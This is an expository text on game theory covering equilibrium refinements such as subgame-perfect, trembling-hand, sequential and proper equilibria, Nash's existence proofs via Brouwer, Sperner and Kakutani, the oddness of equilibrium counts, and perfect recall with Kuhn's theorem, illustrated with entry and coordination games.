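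The construction gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a combination of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame consists of a node and everything after it, provided that no information set contains nodes both inside and outside that part of the tree. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the part that begins at the incumbent's node, where only Accommodate is an equilibrium. So (In, Accommodate) is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965. Every finite game with perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what she knew or did, has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because we can solve the smallest subgames first, replace each with the payoffs of one of its equilibria, and then repeat the process.

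### Trembling hands

Subgame perfection may fail to rule out empty threats when a player cannot tell two positions apart. Suppose the entrant can come in by either of two routes, with the original payoffs on each, and the incumbent sees the entry but not the route. The incumbent's information set then contains two nodes, so neither starts a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent threatens to fight is now subgame perfect, although the threat is still empty.

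Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, therefore proposed a second test, based on mistakes. Suppose a player's hand may tremble at every information set, so that she takes each available action with at least some tiny probability. Play then sometimes reaches every information set, so her plan for any of them can affect her expected payoff. A trembling-hand equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such disturbed games as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero.

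In the original entry game, suppose the entrant must come in with probability at least ε and the incumbent must fight with probability at least δ. Accommodating earns the incumbent at least 2ε more than fighting, so it fights as rarely as it can, with probability δ. The entrant then earns 1 − 2δ by coming in, which is positive for small δ, so it comes in as often as it can, with probability 1 − ε. As ε and δ go to zero, only the equilibrium (In, Accommodate) remains. The same reasoning removes the empty threat to fight when the incumbent cannot see the entrant's route.

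Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has a trembling-hand equilibrium. The proof puts a separate agent in charge of each information set, as Kuhn had imagined, and gives her the payoffs of the player she acts for. In a disturbed game, each agent picks from a closed, bounded and convex set of probabilities, and her payoff is linear in them. These conditions are enough for the argument behind Nash's existence theorem, so every disturbed game has an equilibrium. These equilibria all lie in one closed and bounded set, so some sequence of them converges as the mistakes shrink to zero, and its limit is a trembling-hand equilibrium.

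With perfect recall, if none of a player's agents can gain by deviating alone, the player cannot gain by changing several actions together. Without perfect recall, the definition still makes formal sense, but Hillas and Kvasov argue in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall* that it is the wrong one, and that Selten and the other inventors of such concepts knew this.

Kreps and Wilson reached a similar result by adding beliefs. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs, where a belief is the probability a player assigns to each node in an information set if play reaches that set. At every information set, the player's strategy must be optimal from there on, given her beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be limits of probabilities calculated from strategies that give every action positive probability, as those strategies approach the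 equilibrium. Every trembling-hand equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. Trembling-hand equilibrium is slightly stricter than sequential equilibrium because an action must be optimal while mistakes still occur, not only in the limit. For almost all payoffs, the two concepts give the same strategies.

### Does the table hold everything that matters?

You can see that the threat to fight is empty by looking at the incumbent's node in the tree, but the table leaves out that node. The table would be the same if the incumbent had to decide without knowing whether the entrant would come in, and in that case Fight would not be a plan for responding to entry later.

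The table still shows that Accommodate weakly dominates Fight, meaning that it never does worse and does better against In. A rule against weakly dominated strategies would therefore eliminate the threat without a tree, but such a rule becomes unreliable when applied repeatedly. The following table adapts an example from Hillas and Kohlberg.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 2, 1 |
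| Middle | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

Top is better than Middle and Bottom whatever the other player does. If we delete Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, and the prediction is (Top, Left). If we delete Middle first, Right weakly dominates Left, and the prediction is (Top, Right).

A harder case shows why theorists disagree about the table. Suppose an entrant can enter either well funded or poorly funded, and the incumbent sees the entry but not the funding. A price war against a poorly funded entrant is cheap and profitable for the incumbent. Hillas and Kohlberg use a game with the same structure.

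```
              Entrant
             /       \
          Out         In
          /             \
       0, 2           Entrant
                     /        \
           Well funded        Shoestring
                /                  \
          Incumbent - - - - - - Incumbent
           /     \               /     \
       Fight   Accom.        Fight   Accom.
        /          \          /          \
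    -1, -1        1, 1     -2, 2        0, 1
```

The entrant's payoff is 1 higher with good funding than with shoestring funding, whatever the incumbent does. An entrant that has come in will therefore choose good funding. The incumbent will expect this and accommodate, so the entrant will come in. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

If the entrant chooses once among "Out", "Well funded" and "Shoestring", instead of making two decisions in a row, the reduced table is the same as before.

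| | Incumbent: Fight | Incumbent: Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Well funded | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Shoestring | −2, 2 | 0, 1 |

On the new tree, Out with Fight is a sequential equilibrium. The incumbent expects no entry, so it must attribute any entry to a mistake. If it believes that the mistake was "Shoestring" with probability b, fighting earns it 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1 and accommodating earns it 1. Fighting is therefore optimal when b is at least 2/3, and the definition of sequential equilibrium allows that belief. On the first tree, by contrast, the incumbent must believe that an entrant that came in by mistake would still choose its funding sensibly.

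Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who took up their view in 1986, count this against the tree, because the firm faces the same three options with the same consequences and only the drawing has changed. They mainly argue that a player who has to fix a complete plan in advance can think through everything that would occur to her during play, with the same effect on her incentives. If she would gain by changing her choice at a later node, she can make that change in the plan.

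A theorem by F. B. Thompson supports them. His RAND Corporation paper, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, describes four simple changes to a tree. Two are the steps that Battigalli and colleagues later used: exchanging simultaneous moves, and merging or splitting one player's consecutive moves, as in the funding example. The third adds a move that makes no difference, such as asking the incumbent to choose between Fight and Accommodate even after Out, without telling it what the entrant did. The fourth, inflation or deflation, splits or joins information sets whose nodes the player's own earlier moves already separate. Thompson proved that two finite trees have the same reduced table, apart from labels, exactly when a finite series of these changes turns one into the other. Anyone who thinks the table leaves something out therefore has to say which of these changes matters.

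Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argued that the inflation-deflation transformation alters a game's strategic features. But they also showed that, for games with perfect recall, we can do without it if we modify another transformation slightly, so the objection loses most of its force.

Selten drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, calling the normal form "an inadequate representation of the extensive form". Suppose the entrant trembles, and its mistakes in the three-row table produce "Shoestring" more than twice as often as "Well funded". Fight is then the incumbent's best reply to those mistakes, so Out with Fight is a trembling-hand equilibrium of the table. But in the two-step tree, the entrant chooses its funding after entering, and the same strategies require the incumbent to expect it to choose foolishly. The table does not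 show this order of moves. Kreps and Wilson's requirement, that every decision be part of an optimal strategy for the remainder of the game, therefore has to be applied to a tree, which shows what remains after each move.

Those who thought the table was enough responded with a stricter test for mistakes. In a proper equilibrium, which the economist Roger Myerson introduced in 1978, players make mistakes that lose more far less often than mistakes that lose less. Against an incumbent that fights, "Shoestring" loses 2 and "Well funded" loses 1, so nearly all mistaken entrants are well funded. The incumbent should then accommodate, so Out with Fight is not a proper equilibrium, which can be shown from the table alone. Van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a table corresponds to a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that table.

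Adding a mixture of existing strategies to the table as a new row gives no player a new option, but it can change which equilibria are proper. Hillas and Kohlberg report that no concept that selects single equilibria can both respect backward induction and ignore all such changes. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore proposed sets of equilibria as solutions, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a definite recommendation.

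Trembles on the tree, where players may make mistakes at each information set, also cause problems. In an example of van Damme's, player 1 can secure a payoff of 1 by her own two moves, or she can let player 2 decide, and he will give her 1 unless he makes a mistake. Letting him decide is weakly dominated, but it survives Selten's test because she may think her own mistakes are more likely than his. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, propose a refinement that avoids weakly dominated strategies both for whole players and for their agents, who each act at a single information set.

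Another criticism is that backward induction assumes players will act rationally even after someone has acted irrationally. Van Damme notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern already had this doubt in 1944. Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, weakened the requirement so that a player's strategy has to be optimal only at information sets that the strategy itself does not rule out. Robert Aumann disagreed, and proved in 1995 that in games with perfect information, common knowledge that everyone is rational implies the backward-induction result.

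Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, makes the disagreement more precise by comparing trembles over single moves with trembles over complete plans. If players tremble over moves, a surprising move is a slip by a rational player who will behave sensibly afterwards, whereas if they tremble over plans, it comes from a player who was irrational all along. On the two-step tree, an incumbent that thinks an irrational firm has entered with little money will fight, so a rational entrant will stay out. For almost all payoffs, the outcomes that survive trembles over plans are the trembling-hand equilibrium outcomes of the table, and also those that survive Harsanyi's small private disturbances of the payoffs.

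On this reading, the table lists the incentives correctly, and theorists disagree only about what to infer from an unexpected move. Neither the strategic form nor the extensive form settles that question, though theorists who trust backward induction assume that unexpected moves are mistakes. In the original entry game the assumption makes no difference, because fighting is worse for the incumbent against any entrant, rational or not, so the threat to fight isn't credible either way.

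In 1978 Selten studied a version of the game in which the incumbent owns a chain of stores and faces a new entrant in each of 20 towns, one after another, with everyone watching. In the last town the incumbent will accommodate, since there are no later entrants to deter. The result in the 19th town therefore cannot affect the 20th, so it accommodates there too, and so on back to the first. It earns 20 in all. If it fought in the first three towns and frightened off the other 17 entrants, it would earn −3 + 34 = 31. Selten found that people accept the backward argument but still expect the incumbent to fight early on, and concluded that perfect rationality may be a poor guide to human behavior. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, thought the problem was in the model instead. They showed in 1982 that if entrants see even a tiny chance that the incumbent prefers fighting,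 an ordinary incumbent would fight any entrant while many towns remain, so the early entrants will stay out.

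## Nash's proof in a coordination game with three equilibria

We found the equilibria of the earlier games by direct calculation. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has at least one, even if the game is too large for anyone to find it. We can follow the short proof with numbers in a game that has three equilibria.

This game is the friends' evening out from the discussion of matching pennies, except that neither friend can buy a ticket in advance. They choose simultaneously and without talking between the opera, which he prefers, and football, which she prefers.

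| | She: Opera | She: Football |
|---|---|---|
| He: Opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| He: Football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose he goes to the opera with probability p and she goes there with probability q. He expects 2q from the opera and 1 − q from football, so the opera is better for him when q is above 1/3. She expects p from the opera and 2(1 − p) from football, so the opera is better for her when p is above 2/3.

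If one friend is certain to go to a place, the other's only best reply is to go there too, so there are two equilibria in pure strategies, one at each place. In any other equilibrium both must mix, so by the indifference principle q = 1/3 and p = 2/3, and each goes to their favorite place with probability 2/3. They meet with probability 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and each expects a payoff of 2/3. Both would do better in either pure equilibrium, where even the friend who goes to their less preferred place gets 1.

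### Nash's map

A fixed point of a function is a point that the function sends to itself. In his 1951 paper, Nash constructed a function that sends each combination of mixed strategies to a combination of mixed strategies. Its fixed points are exactly the equilibria, and a theorem from topology guarantees that at least one exists.

Let σ be a combination of mixed strategies, uᵢ(σ) player i's expected payoff, and uᵢ(a, σ) her expected payoff if she switched to the pure strategy a while the others kept to σ. The function works in two steps.

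1. Find the gain from each pure strategy, gᵢ(a) = max(0, uᵢ(a, σ) − uᵢ(σ)). A pure strategy that does no better than her current mixture has a gain of zero.
2. Add the gains to her probabilities and rescale them so that they sum to 1 again. The new probability of a is (σᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Gᵢ), where Gᵢ is the sum of all her gains.

Suppose each friend tosses a fair coin. His expected payoff is 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 0.75. The opera would give him 1 and football 0.5, so his gains are 0.25 for the opera and 0 for football. His new probability of going to the opera is (0.5 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.6, and by symmetry she now goes to football with probability 0.6. If we apply the function again, the opera gives him 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and his mixture gives 0.72. His gain is 0.08, and his probability of going to the opera rises to 0.68 / 1.08, or about 0.63.

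Nash's map is continuous. Expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities, so they vary continuously, and the larger of a continuous quantity and zero is also continuous. The denominator is never less than 1, so the division preserves continuity.

L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In the friends' game, each combination of strategies is a point (p, q) in a square with sides of length 1. In general, a player's mixed strategies form a line segment if she has two pure strategies, a triangle if she has three, and a tetrahedron or its higher-dimensional equivalent if she has more. These shapes are all simplices. The combinations of strategies form a product of simplices, which is closed, bounded and convex, so Nash's map has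 a fixed point.

We still have to show that the fixed points are exactly the equilibria. In an equilibrium, no pure strategy does better than the player's current strategy, so all gains are zero and the map leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

For the other direction, suppose that the map leaves σ unchanged. Player i's payoff is an average of what the pure strategies she uses would earn. The least profitable strategy she uses, say a, can't earn more than this average, so its gain is zero. The map therefore turns its probability σᵢ(a) into σᵢ(a) / (1 + Gᵢ). Since σᵢ(a) is positive and the map leaves it unchanged, Gᵢ must be zero. Hence no pure strategy does better than σᵢ, so σᵢ is a best reply. The same argument applies to every player, so σ is an equilibrium.

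### Applying the map again and again

If we keep applying the map from 50/50, his probability of going to the opera goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.63 and 0.644, and approaches 2/3. The probabilities converge to the mixed equilibrium because the starting point is symmetric. The game and the map both stay the same if we swap the two friends and also swap the two places. So if both friends start with the same probability of going to their favorite place, these probabilities stay equal to each other at every step, and the mixed equilibrium is the only equilibrium where they are equal.

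Nash used the same idea to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that all the game's symmetries leave unchanged. The symmetric combinations form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the map sends that set into itself, so Brouwer's theorem applies. In the friends' game this set is a diagonal of the square, where q = 1 − p. A symmetric equilibrium need not be good, and in this game it is the worst of the three for both friends.

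If p starts above 2/3 and q above 1/3, the opera is the better choice for both friends, so each application of the map raises both probabilities, and they approach 1. If p and q start below those values, they fall toward 0, and the friends end up at the football.

In matching pennies the map can move away from the only equilibrium. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability 0.6 and the matcher with probability 0.5. After four steps, player 1's probability is about 0.32 and the matcher's is 0.5 again. Player 1 started 0.1 above his equilibrium probability of 0.5 and is now about 0.18 below it.

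Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics of the Nash Map*, proved that in two-player games with two strategies each, repeating the map leads to one of three types of behavior. Their examples are the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Kitchens (2008), in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*, describes the first type as games with a dominant strategy, where the behavior is trivial. Chicken has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, and renaming one driver's actions gives it the same structure as the friends' game.

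Nash's proof uses the map only to show that a fixed point exists, so it doesn't matter whether applying the map repeatedly converges. But economists have often defended equilibrium by arguing that players who keep adjusting their strategies will eventually reach one. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no adjustment rule can do this in every game if the rule is a continuous function of the players' current strategies and meets a few further conditions. The games in their proof are degenerate, meaning they have coincidental ties between payoffs.

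Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that convergent rules exist for games without such ties. The simplest one moves the players in a straight line toward a particular equilibrium, but someone must find that equilibrium first. They conjecture that if a rule converges in every game, its individual steps are too hard to compute, unless equilibria are easy to find. That seems to me a much weaker defense of equilibrium than the one the economists had in mind.

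### Brouwer's theorem on a small triangle

Nash's proof relies mainly on Brouwer's theorem. We can prove Brouwer's theorem by counting, using a lemma that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. Take a triangle with corners labeled 1, 2 and 3, and divide it into smaller triangles. Label every new corner 1, 2 or 3. A new corner on a side of the large triangle must get the label of one of that side's two ends, and a new corner in the interior can get any label.

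```
            3
           / \
          /   \
         1 --- 2
        / \   / \
       /   \ /   \
      1 --- 2 --- 2
```

By Sperner's lemma, the number of small triangles with all three labels is always odd, so there is at least one. The example has exactly one, at the top.

To prove the lemma, we treat the small triangles as rooms and every edge between a 1 and a 2 as a door. A room with all three labels has one door, a room with the labels 1 and 2 but no 3 has two, and any other room has none. Outside doors can only be on the bottom side, since neither of the other sides has both a 1 and a 2. Along the bottom, from the corner labeled 1 to the corner labeled 2, the label changes an odd number of times, so the number of outside doors is odd.

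Each walk enters through an outside door and continues without turning back. In the example, the only outside door is at the bottom left. It leads to a room with the labels 1, 2, 1, whose other door leads to the middle room, and from there the walk reaches the top room, which has no other door. A walk from outside ends either in a room with all three labels or outside again. Walks that end outside use two outside doors each, and the number of outside doors is odd, so an odd number of walks must end in a room with all three labels. A walk that starts in any other room with all three labels must end in another such room, so these remaining rooms come in pairs and the total is odd.

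To get from the lemma to Brouwer's theorem, we describe each point x of the triangle by three nonnegative coordinates that add up to 1, so the corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let f be a continuous function from the triangle to itself. We label each point x with the number of a coordinate that is positive at x and that f does not increase. Such a coordinate always exists because the coordinates of f(x) also add up to 1, so the positive coordinates of x can't all increase. On the side between corners 1 and 2, the third coordinate is zero, so no point there gets the label 3, and the other sides work the same way. The labels therefore satisfy Sperner's condition, so some small triangle has all three.

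If we divide the large triangle more and more finely, we get smaller and smaller triangles with all three labels, and some sequence of them converges to a single point z. There are points arbitrarily close to z where f does not increase the first coordinate, and likewise for the second and the third. Since f is continuous, it does not increase any coordinate at z. The coordinates of z and of f(z) both add up to 1, so none can decrease either, and f(z) = z.

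The same argument works for simplices of any dimension. It also works for the friends' square, because we can continuously deform a square into a triangle and back. If some continuous function on the square had no fixed point, we could turn it into a continuous function on the triangle that had none.

### A proof checked by computer

In *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, Lyu and Li (2026) wrote a complete proof of Nash's theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also count rooms and doors, but start from a theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf rather than Sperner's lemma.

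Scarf's theorem starts from a finite set of points instead of a triangle divided into smaller ones. There are several rankings of the points, each ranking has its own color, and each point is assigned one of these colors. A group of points and a set of colors C form a cell if no point in the whole set ranks above the group's lowest member in every ranking in C. A cell is a room if it has as many points as colors, and a door if it has one more color than points. Removing a point from a room, or adding a color to it, can give one of its doors. A door with no points leads in from outside and belongs to exactly one room, while every other door belongs to exactly two. A parity argument like Sperner's then shows that an odd number of rooms are "colorful", meaning that the colors of a room's points are exactly the colors in its set C.

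To reach Brouwer's theorem, Lyu and Li use the points of a simplex whose coordinates are all multiples of 1/l, for some whole number l. Each ranking orders these points by one coordinate, with a rule for breaking ties, and a point's color is a coordinate that the function f does not lower. They prove that any two points of the same room differ by less than 2(n + 1)/l in each coordinate, where n is the number of coordinates. As l grows, the rooms shrink, and colorful rooms approach a fixed point of f.

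Nash's theorem needs a product of simplices, so Lyu and Li fit the product into one larger simplex. In the friends' game, for example, he might choose the opera with probability 0.6 and the football with probability 0.4, while she chooses them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Halving all four numbers gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), a point in a tetrahedron. To go back, we rescale each friend's pair to add up to 1. This fails at a point such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), where her pair adds up to zero, so Lyu and Li first push such points toward the center of the tetrahedron.

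The whole proof takes 4,768 lines. Scarf's theorem takes up 2,600 of them, and the last part, which contains Nash's map and the argument about the least profitable strategy, takes up only 584. Most of the proof's length therefore goes to the theorem that Nash could take for granted.

### The first proof, by best replies

Nash's map is a roundabout way to look for equilibria. Sending each combination of strategies to the players' best replies to it would be more natural, since an equilibrium is a combination that is a best reply to itself. But Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to that map because best replies can change abruptly. His best reply is football for certain when q is just below 1/3 and the opera for certain when q is just above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, every strategy is a best reply.

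Nash's first proof, published in 1950 in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, gets around this by mapping each combination of strategies to the set of all best replies to it. The proof relies on a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941. According to Park's *A History of the Nash Equilibrium Theorem in the Fixed Point Theory* (2011), Kakutani wanted simpler proofs of von Neumann's minimax theorem and of a related lemma.

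Kakutani's theorem concerns a closed, bounded and convex set X and a rule Φ that assigns a subset Φ(x) of X to each point x in X. At least one point x belongs to its own set Φ(x) if the following conditions hold.

- Φ(x) is never empty.
- Φ(x) is always convex.
- Φ has a closed graph. That is, if the points x₁, x₂, … converge to x, the points y₁, y₂, … converge to y, and each yₖ belongs to Φ(xₖ), then y belongs to Φ(x).

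Let Φ(σ) be the set of all combinations in which each player uses a best reply to σ. It is never empty, because one of a player's finitely many pure strategies must do at least as well as the others. It is convex, because if two strategies both earn the highest possible payoff against σ, so does any mixture of them. Φ has a closed graph because payoffs are continuous. If xₖ → x, yₖ → y and each yₖ is a best reply to xₖ, then y is a best reply to x. So some σ belongs to Φ(σ), and it is an equilibrium.

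In the diagram of the friends' game, the line of o's marks his best replies to each value of q, the line of #'s marks her best replies to each value of p, and the stars mark the three equilibria, where the lines meet.

```
 her q
  1  |               ########*
     |               #       o
     |               #       o
     |               #       o
 1/3 oooooooooooooooo*oooooooo
     o               #
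  0  *################--------
     0              2/3      1   his p
```

A closed graph means that both lines include their corners. His best reply is p = 1 for every q above 1/3 and p = 0 for every q below it, so by closedness both are best replies at q = 1/3. The set of best replies is also convex, so at q = 1/3 it contains every p between 0 and 1, which gives the horizontal part of his line.

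Nash thanked the mathematician David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem, but in 1951 he called the Brouwer proof "a considerable improvement" over the earlier proof based on Kakutani's theorem. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) mentions several other proofs and reports that they all use one of these two theorems.

### What goes wrong without mixing

Matching pennies with a hidden coin has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so at least one of Kakutani's conditions must fail if the players cannot mix. The only strategy combinations are then the four corners of the square. At each corner, the winner's only best reply is to leave the coin as it is, and the loser's is to turn it over. Each set of best replies therefore contains one point, so it is nonempty and convex, and the graph is closed because there are only finitely many points. But the set of combinations is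 not convex, because it consists of four separate points.

Suppose instead that the players may mix, but we count only pure strategies as best replies. The set of combinations is now the whole square, which is convex. When both players mix half and half, all four corners are best replies but the points between them are not, so the set of best replies is not convex. This set leaves out the center, which is the mixed equilibrium.

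The friends' game has pure equilibria, but no theorem guarantees them for games in general. Nash's proof requires each player's set of best replies to be nonempty and convex. The set may not be convex if a player forgets her own moves and randomizes separately at each one, and it may be empty if a player has infinitely many strategies.

### Which equilibrium?

Nash's theorem doesn't determine which of the three equilibria the friends should play. Unlike in a zero-sum game, the choice matters, because if he aims for the opera equilibrium and she aims for the football one, they miss each other and get nothing. Nash called a game "solvable" only if its equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so the friends' game is unsolvable in this sense.

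One of Nash's own examples is close to this game. Two players want to coordinate on (a, α), with payoffs of 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, or on (b, β), with those payoffs reversed. If they fail to coordinate, the player who chose a or α loses 1 and the other loses 4. In a third, mixed equilibrium, player 1 chooses a with probability 1/4 and player 2 chooses α with probability 3/8. Nash reported that people tended toward (a, α) in tests. He gave no reason, but it is probably that a and α lose less if coordination fails.

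Blagojević and Schütte (2026), in *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games*, propose a stricter definition of equilibrium. In a bilateral equilibrium, no two players can change their strategies together so that either of them gains. Their example is two friends who both prefer an amusement park to camping and don't want to go alone. Going to the park together is a bilateral equilibrium, while camping together is only an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The opera and the football both fail the stricter test, because moving together to the other place benefits one of the players. Bilateral equilibria are therefore no help when the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, and Nash's theorem does not guarantee that a bilateral equilibrium exists.

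### Almost always an odd number

Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that, apart from degenerate cases, a finite game has a finite and odd number of equilibria. Harsanyi (1973), in *Oddness of the number of equilibrium points*, gave a new proof and defined the exceptions precisely. If we fix the number of players and strategies, a game is a list of payoffs, which we can treat as a point in space. A two-by-two game has eight payoffs, so it is a point in eight-dimensional space. The exceptional games form a closed set of measure zero in the space of payoffs, so if we drew the payoffs at random from, say, a normal distribution, we would get an exceptional game with probability zero. Because the set is closed, a game that is not exceptional stays that way if its payoffs change slightly.

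Harsanyi's proof adds an artificial incentive to mix strategies. Each player maximizes 1 − t times her own payoff plus t times the sum of the logarithms of her probabilities. When t is 1, only the logarithms count, and the only equilibrium has every player giving equal probability to each of her pure strategies. As t falls to 0, the equilibria trace curves, which can end only at the equilibrium at t = 1 or at an equilibrium of the original game. One curve connects the equilibrium at t = 1 to an equilibrium of the original game, and every other curve joins two equilibria of the original game, so the original game has an odd number of equilibria. Sperner's lemma uses the same pairing argument.

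In the friends' game, let p be the probability that he goes to the opera. The curve from the starting point has p = 1/2 at first, about 0.545 at t = 1/2 and 2/3 at t = 0, so it leads to the mixed equilibrium. A second curve joins the two pure equilibria.

*Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) notes that two-by-two games generally have either one or three equilibria, and that the number changes as a payoff passes a threshold. The suspects' game has one. If we raise the payoff for staying quiet alone from 0 to 1.5, staying quiet becomes the best reply to a suspect who finks, and there are three equilibria. In two of them exactly one suspect finks, and in the other each stays quiet with probability 1/3. At the threshold, where that payoff is exactly 1, a suspect whose partner finks for certain is indifferent between her two choices, and there are infinitely many equilibria.

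Nash had already published an exception with an even number of equilibria. In his Example 6, both players get 1 if they choose a and α, and 0 otherwise. The only equilibria are (a, α) and (b, β), the latter because a player who switches alone still gets 0. Nash called (b, β) "an example of instability", since a player should switch if there is any chance that the other will. If we change the payoff from (b, β) to 0.1 for each player, a third equilibrium appears, in which each player chooses a or α with probability 1/11. If we change it to −0.1, only (a, α) remains. Nash's example lies on the border between these cases, where the mixed equilibrium merges with (b, β).

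A result that holds for almost all tables can fail for games on trees, because a tree can force ties in its table. In the market-entry game, two cells of the table come from the same end of the tree, where the entrant stays out. Changing the payoffs there changes both cells together, so the tie remains and there are still infinitely many equilibria after small changes to the tree's payoffs. For such games, Kreps and Wilson's result about the number of equilibrium outcomes is more useful.

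## A player who forgets her own move: perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player draws one complete plan at random before play. People rarely randomize this way. A poker player decides whether to bluff when she sees her cards, without first drawing a plan for every possible hand. She is using a behavior strategy, which assigns a probability distribution over actions to each information set. Each time she reaches an information set, she draws an action independently from its distribution.

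Behavior strategies are also much shorter to write down. A player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure strategies, so a mixed strategy takes 1,023 numbers to describe (the last probability follows from the others), while a behavior strategy takes ten. For some players, however, behavior strategies can't do everything that mixed strategies can.

Suppose a player chooses L or R, forgets which she chose, and then chooses L or R again.

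```
                  She
                /     \
              L         R
             /           \
          She - - - - - - She
          /  \            /  \
         L    R          L    R
        /      \        /      \
       LL      LR      RL      RR
```

She has two information sets and four pure strategies, named after the ends they lead to: LL, LR, RL and RR. One of her mixed strategies is to toss a coin before the game and play LL on heads and RR on tails. The ends LL and RR then each have probability 1/2, and she never reaches the other two.

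No behavior strategy gives the same result. Suppose she plays L with probability p at her first move and q at her second. We need pq = 1/2 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2. Expanding the second equation and substituting pq = 1/2 gives p + q = 1. But then pq = p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

The mixed strategy succeeds because a single coin toss settles both moves. Heymann and colleagues make this explicit in their definitions by giving each of a player's decisions its own random number between 0 and 1. A mixed strategy lets every decision depend on all of these numbers, while a behavior strategy lets each decision depend only on its own number.

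If the forgetful player is alone, this does not hurt her, because a lone player gains nothing by mixing her pure strategies, as Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. It can hurt her when she has an opponent. Suppose he guesses her first move, and she wins 1 if her two moves match and his guess is wrong. The mixed strategy above wins half the time, whatever he guesses. With a behavior strategy she wins with probability pq if he guesses R and (1 − p)(1 − q) if he guesses L. The product of these two numbers is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4, and she can guarantee only half as much as with the mixed strategy.

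A forgetful player may be unable to use the mixed strategy, because she has to remember how the coin landed, and if she can remember that, she could presumably remember her first move. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, describe such mixed strategies as unplayable for this reason. The objection is weaker if the "player" is an organization, an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein trace to a 1957 paper by John Isbell. Headquarters can toss the coin before play and give each agent an instruction, even if the agents can't reach one another later. But some teams cannot agree on a joint plan before each play. F. B. Thompson, whose theorem on equivalent trees was mentioned with the market-entry game, gave such teams as one reason to study behavior strategies in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* (1952).

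### Turning a behavior strategy into a mixed one

The opposite conversion is easy. If the forgetful player chooses L with probability 0.6 at her first move and 0.5 at her second, we multiply the probabilities of her choices to get the weights of her four plans: 0.3 for LL, 0.3 for LR, 0.2 for RL and 0.2 for RR.

The same recipe works for any player who never meets the same information set twice in one play. The weight of a pure strategy is the product of the probabilities that the behavior strategy gives to its actions. The probability that the mixed strategy leads to a given end is the sum of the weights of all the pure strategies that choose her actions on the path there. These pure strategies may choose anything at her other information sets, and the probabilities at each of those sets add up to 1, so they drop out of the sum. This leaves the product of the probabilities along the path,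 which is also what the behavior strategy gives. Thompson credits this result to Norman Dalkey, a colleague at RAND. The result can fail if a play meets an information set twice, as happens to the absent-minded driver in a later section.

So in ordinary games mixed strategies can produce every probability distribution over outcomes that behavior strategies can, and in the forgetful player's game they can produce others as well.

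### What perfect recall requires

Perfect recall closes this gap. Kuhn introduced the condition in 1953 and explained that under it each player is "allowed by the rules of the game to remember" what she knew and chose at her earlier moves. It is therefore a condition on the information sets, so a player with a bad memory can still have perfect recall if the rules let her take notes.

The record of a player's decision node lists, in order, the information sets of hers that the path to the node has passed through and the action she took at each. A player has perfect recall if any two nodes in the same information set of hers have the same record. A game has perfect recall if all its players do.

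The forgetful player fails the test because the record is "first set, L" at the left node of her second information set and "first set, R" at the right node.

In the next game, she has perfect recall. She first chooses *L* or *R*. *R* ends the game. After *L*, another player chooses *u* or *d* without her seeing which, and she then chooses *a* or *b*. The game is zero-sum, and the numbers are her payoffs.

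```
                      She
                    /     \
                  L         R
                 /           \
               He             0
             /    \
           u        d
          /          \
       She - - - - - - She
       /  \            /  \
      a    b          a    b
     /      \        /      \
    2       -3     -2        3
```

Both nodes in her second information set have the record "first set, L". She doesn't know what he did, but she remembers everything she has done and known. The game therefore has perfect recall but not perfect information. Every game with perfect information has perfect recall, because each information set contains a single node, so no two nodes in a set can have different records.

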